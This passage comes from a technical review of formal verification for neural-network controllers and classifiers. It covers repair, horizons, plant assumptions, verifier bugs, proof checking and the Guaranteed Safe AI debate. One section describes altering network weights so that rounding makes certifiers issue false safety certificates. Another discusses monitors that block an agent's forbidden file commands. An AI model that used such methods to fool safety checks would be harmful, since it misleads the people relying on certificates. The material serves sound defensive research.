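5. After any retraining, verify the whole starting set again.

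Li and colleagues also split regions during training, wherever gradient steps can't push the lower bound above zero.

The last step of the procedure is necessary because retraining can change the policy everywhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this by using controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When verification fails, their method searches backwards from the failure for the latest step at which a different action would still have helped, and changes only the cells involved. One car controller was safe in 1,000 sampled runs, but verification failed at the third step. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to certify it. It's unclear whether the original controller could fail in rare cases or the bounds were just too loose to prove it safe.

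For five cruise controllers, this kind of repair changed about 8% of the cells, while retraining on the verifier's failures changed 97%. Both methods produced certified controllers and used a known description of all states from which a crash is unavoidable. Without that description, the repair still produced certified versions of all five controllers and changed about 13% of the cells. Kresse and colleagues also retrained ReLU controllers without the description for another 200,000 steps, but none became safe in every sampled run. Their repair method doesn't work on ReLU networks because changing one weight usually affects many states. Wu and colleagues use separate policies for failing regions, which leaves the existing certificates intact.

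### Lost performance

Lane following is the clearest case of a policy that became certifiable but got worse at its task. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the ideal position, angle and speed. Over 500 steps, a total reward of 383 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.27, and 214 to about 0.85. The safety limits keep the car within 0.7 of the centre of the lane, so much of the difference is probably in its speed, and a slower car is easier to certify.

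Image classifiers show the same trade-off more systematically, because the weight κ controls it directly. For changes of up to 8/255 in small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues trained one network with κ falling from 1 to 0.5 and another with κ = 0 throughout. The second network certified 2.6 percentage points more of the images but misclassified 8.6 points more of the unmodified ones.

Making a policy certifiable doesn't always reduce its reward. In the other four tasks from Wu and colleagues, the certified policies earned about as much as the best alternative or somewhat less. The repaired cruise controllers earned 3,861 on average, up from 2,434 before the repair, presumably because the original controllers lost reward by crashing.

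### Policies fitted to one verifier

A network trained with one kind of bound can be hard to certify with another, even one that is normally tighter. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with interval bounds, for pixel changes of up to 0.3. Intervals failed to certify 10.7% of the test images, CROWN failed on 65.3%, and a method equivalent to Fast-Lin failed on 97.8%. The interval certificates are still valid, but the network may no longer be easy to certify if a user needs a different property or has a plant that intervals handle badly.

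The final verifier should therefore also compute the bounds used in training and keep the tighter bound each time. No comparable test exists for policies in a loop. The navigation benchmark is mildly reassuring, because its robustly trained controller was much easier to verify with both CORA and CROWN-Reach, even though these tools use different set representations.

### Horizons too short for slow drift

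Training for a fixed horizon does not penalise a policy for becoming unsafe afterwards. In lane following, cars start up to 0.5 from the centre and must stay within 0.7. If a policy let the car drift outwards by 0.002 per step, the car would be at most 0.66 from the centre after 80 steps, and the policy would pass the check. But a car that started 0.5 from the centre would leave the lane after 100 steps. The quadrotor horizons of 50 and 15 steps are even shorter in real time, lasting one second and 0.3 seconds at 0.02 seconds per step.

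None of these papers reports a certified policy that later reached an unsafe state. Wu and colleagues ran their policies from 10 million sampled starts for all 500 steps without a failure, which puts the failure rate for such starts below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. Policies with recurrent layers carry an extra risk, because a slower memory tightens the bounds over a short horizon but not over a long one.

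A longer horizon only postpones the problem. If the policy has to run indefinitely, it makes more sense to train it towards an invariant, either by penalising changes in the boxes at late time steps or by training the policy jointly with a barrier function.

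## Judging what a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about a set of starting states, some plant equations and the network's weights. Anyone relying on one has to check that all of these match the system that will run.

### Starting states, disturbances and horizon

The cruise-control certificate assumes that the front car brakes with a command of −2, which soon slows it by 2 metres per second every second. Emergency braking can be about four times as hard. With a command of −8, the front car would stop after about 4.5 seconds. After 5 seconds, a following car that held its speed at 30 metres per second would be about 8 metres behind it, but the property requires 52 metres. The network might brake in time, but the certificate doesn't cover this case.

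The horizon can also end too early. In the aircraft collision benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the two aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting, but the property covers only the first 10 seconds, so even a complete proof would stop 15 seconds before they meet.

Some gaps come from how a tool handles the problem. The unicycle benchmark allows a small error in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treats that error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the run. This hardly matters for an error of 0.0001, but it would for gusts of wind. CORA's results table lists the cart and pole as verified, and only an asterisk indicates that the proof covers a smaller starting set.

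### The plant equations and the time step

Three tools proved that the single pendulum stays in its safe range. The equations they used leave out friction and set the beam length to 0.5 and gravitational acceleration to 1. On Earth, a pendulum would need a beam about 4.9 metres long to fall at that rate. These equations are fine for comparing tools, but the proof doesn't cover the certified controller on a real half-metre pendulum.

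A verifier can allow for some mismatch by replacing fixed numbers with ranges. In the cruise-control equations, the number 2 determines how quickly the car responds to a command, and a car with worn brakes may respond more slowly. If the verifier treats this number as an extra input between 1.5 and 2.5, the certificate covers every car in that range. A disturbance term at each step can cover effects that the equations leave out. Wider ranges make the proof harder. The ranges also have to come from measurements, and no verifier can prove that those measurements included the worst case.

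The plant model includes timing too. A discrete-time certificate covers only the moments at which the verifier computed the state, and the verdict on the pendulum reverses if the controller reacts continuously instead of holding each command until the next one.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds from left to right. Then 1000 + 4 − 1000 gives 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but 1000 − 1000 + 4 gives 4. Real networks keep about 7 digits in 32-bit arithmetic and about 16 in 64-bit arithmetic, and they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

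Most verifiers prove properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, CORA and NNV among them. To test whether this matters, Murray attacked a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has formally verified code. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the difference at an image is larger than L · ε, no perturbation of length ε can reverse it.

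For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at perturbation sizes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the usual sizes found no images that broke a certificate. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors about a million times larger without affecting how the certifier evaluates the network. One digit classifier altered in this way still had 98.3% accuracy. The certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered classifier of small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

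Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, produced even larger differences. They altered a digit classifier so that the same weights gave 98.11% accuracy in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. They tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and DeepPoly, and all ten wrongly certified images on at least two of the altered networks. One of those two networks behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, but a different order of addition would have changed its behaviour.

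These were deliberate attacks, so the risk is greatest for someone who certifies a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the real outputs if the verifier follows the deployed network's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This is realistic for a small controller on a fixed chip but much less so for a large network on changing graphics cards.

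Murray's own certifier instead requires the difference in scores to exceed L · ε by more than rounding could change that difference anywhere in the perturbation set. The table shows the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified, for this method and for a version of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
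|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| Small photographs | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The two methods use different perturbation sets, so the fair comparison is between exact and 32-bit results for the same method. Murray's 32-bit figures also rely on extra measurements in higher precision. Without these, the last figure falls to 16.96%. Neither method loses anything in 64-bit arithmetic. Since controllers are usually small, running them in 64 bits is probably the easiest fix.

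In a closed loop, rounding errors can build up as relaxation errors do. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, a new error of one millionth at each step adds up to about 0.045 after 50 steps. That could matter for the cart and pole, which has to stay within 0.001 of its target.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program that can have bugs even if its method is sound. These bugs are hard to test for because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to have 206 hidden counterexamples. The counterexamples lie so close to the boundary between two classes that strong attacks didn't find them, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Any verifier that reports a proof of one of the 206 properties these counterexamples violate must be wrong.

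α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported 10 such proofs when they split neurons. Both get their bounds from auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer lie exactly side by side, and silently computed wrong bounds for networks where they don't. Because the two tools shared this library, agreement between them was no evidence that either was right. The developers have since fixed the bug.

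The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, 19 of them on small vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, though neither supports those transformers.

On the competition's regular track in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. An important proof is therefore worth repeating with a second tool that doesn't use the same library as the first.

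### Proofs that a separate program checks

A better safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean, a programming language with a small core that checks mathematical proofs. An outside solver supplies the range of every neuron, the linear bounds, the slopes α and any split conditions. The checker repeats each step of the calculation and rejects the certificate if something doesn't match. A bug in the solver can therefore waste time, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof.

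So far this works only on a small scale. Of 30 digit-classification problems in the style of the competition, Lean proved none with intervals and 6 with CROWN, and optimising the slopes didn't raise that number. An α-CROWN solver outside Lean reported 13 as verified, but these results count as proofs only once the checker has repeated them. On a simpler network with a single linear layer, the checker certified 318 of 360 images, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image. TorchLean doesn't yet have its own branch and bound.

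George and colleagues also trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function. One round of refinement took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long.

Several parts remain outside the proof. A Python program converts competition networks into a format that Lean can read, and an error there would give a valid proof about the wrong network. The code that runs on graphics cards is unverified. Even the six checked results depend on an assumption about rounding, because they used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic its core can't verify. Similarly, the theory in Murray's work has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, but the certifier that produced the results is a separate, unverified Python program.

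### Controllers that use cameras

An equation can give a car's next position but not the image its camera will record there, which depends on the light, the weather, dirt on the lens and everything in view. Without a link from state to image, the verifier can't connect the network's output at one step to its input at the next.

One solution is to train a second network that generates images from the state and a few extra numbers for everything else that varies. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) joins this image generator, the controller and the plant into one network, and unrolls it over several steps. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, an earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the one from this method. For an emergency braking system with larger images, the earlier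 method could not prove any state safe, while the newer one could prove some safe.

These proofs hold only for generated images. If the training data contained no snow, the generator probably won't produce any, and the certificate then doesn't apply on a snowy day.

Another solution is to leave out the images and bound the error in the camera system's estimates. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, also study a taxiing aircraft. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds.

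Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then chose error limits that cover a given share of them. Their method works backwards from the edge of the runway and computes, for each point on a grid of states, whether any sequence of errors within the limits could push the aircraft off the runway. The starting state is safe with limits that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, it is no longer safe with the original controller, but they used the same analysis to find other settings of the controller's steering formula that keep it safe.

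As with CARRL's boxes for sensor noise, this coverage applies to single observations, not to a whole run. If there are ten images a second and the errors are independent, all 200 errors in a run would stay within the limits only about 53% of the time. An error outside the limits may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies. Real images may also produce larger errors than simulated ones.

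The second example is a lunar rover that steers with a neural network. In the dark, its position estimate can drift by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and switching on its headlights resets the error. α,β-CROWN bounds the steering command over all possible estimates, and the backward calculation then gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark. For an ordinary controller on the same task, 10,000 simulated runs from each grid point still missed many unsafe states.

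In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV's estimate of the unsafe region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one from Lin and colleagues. But a grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. The rover's grid has 100 points in each of four dimensions, including time, and bounding the network over it took about half an hour. With a fifth dimension, it would take about two days at the same rate. The backward calculation is also a numerical approximation, so it adds its own error.

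### Probabilistic guarantees

Some tools replace part of the proof with random sampling. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) estimate each hidden neuron's range from sampled inputs instead of computing guaranteed limits. The sampled ranges are narrower, so the lines bounding each ReLU fit it more closely.

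The starting point is a classical result in statistics about the smallest output from n inputs drawn at random from the perturbation set. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the set gives an output no smaller than that minimum. For R = 0.99, 459 samples are enough for 99% confidence.

Up to 1% of the set can still give smaller outputs, and an attacker will look for those inputs. Suppose a network with one input between −1 and 1 fails only within 0.001 of one point. The failing region is 0.1% of the range, and 459 random samples all miss it 63% of the time. With many inputs, the failing region can be so small that no realistic number of samples would find it. Marzari and colleagues therefore add a statistical bound on how far the true minimum can lie below the sampled one. With at least 99% confidence, their method certifies perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case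 methods do.

A probabilistic guarantee may be the best available answer for a problem that no verifier can solve, but it's not a certificate. NNV's entry in the 2025 competition included a method with only probabilistic guarantees alongside its ordinary methods, and the results tables don't separate the two.

A certificate can also be about a probability. For example, a supermartingale gives an upper bound on the chance of failure, and that bound is certain to hold if the model is right. Policy smoothing also bounds a probability, but it estimates the bound from sampled episodes, so the bound itself is subject to sampling error.

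### Language-model agents

Some language networks already have certificates, but the networks are small and the certified properties are modest. The certificates for the film-review Transformer cover one changed word, and those for the Mamba-like networks cover small changes in long texts. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2025 competition included two networks for chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions.

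A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the sentence from those numbers. The property to prove is that the network gives the same class to every point in a box around the sentence's rephrasings. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rephrasing that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

According to Murray, recent work uses Lipschitz constants to certify networks with a billion parameters. Those certificates guarantee that a small change to one input doesn't change one answer. An agent reads, writes and acts many times, so proving what it will do requires much more than handling a large network.

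Text generation is a closed loop, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The induction argument for discrete actions applies if the model always picks the most likely word. If a verifier could prove that swapping a synonym in the prompt changes none of the word choices, the whole answer would stay the same. But as with the Atari policies, each choice the verifier couldn't certify could double the number of possible answers.

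A robustness certificate would prove only that the network's answer stays the same, not that the answer is safe. For an agent that manages files, a verifier would also need a model of the agent's environment. The file system follows exact rules, but the websites the agent visits and the people who write to it don't. The property must also be written as a formula, which is possible for "never delete anything outside this folder" but not for "never delete a file that the user still needs".

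An ordinary program can enforce the second property by checking each command the agent sends to the file system and blocking any that are forbidden. It's then enough to prove that this program is correct, which is much easier than proving the property for the language model. The proof also still holds if the company replaces the model. This works only for harm that a program can detect from the commands, so it wouldn't stop the agent from writing a misleading email.

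### The debate over formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that advanced AI systems should come with guarantees of this kind, because testing can't rule out failures in untested situations. Their proposal has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For a certified cruise controller, the plant equations are the model, the required gap is the specification, and the bound-propagation tool is the verifier.

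Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of it is accurate. He adds that the most serious threats, such as the effects of a new DNA sequence on the human body, are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. The evidence from controllers supports part of his argument. Even for a taxiing aircraft, the camera is the weakest point, and the error limits come from test data.

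One reply is that a model only has to include whatever could cause the failure, and it can use ranges and disturbances where it can't predict exact values. The lunar rover's model doesn't describe any images, yet it is good enough to decide when to switch on the headlights, provided that the position error grows no faster than assumed. This reply is convincing for a machine with a few measurable quantities and known physical limits. It is much weaker for an agent that persuades people or writes software, because nobody knows which ranges would be wide enough.

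Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. That now looks too pessimistic about the work of writing proofs. Murray developed the machine-checked theory of rounding with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. When proofs take less work to write, it becomes practical to check more of the verifier and the arithmetic. But easier proof writing doesn't help anyone find out how a driver, a patient or a crowd will react, which a world model for a general-purpose agent would have to include.
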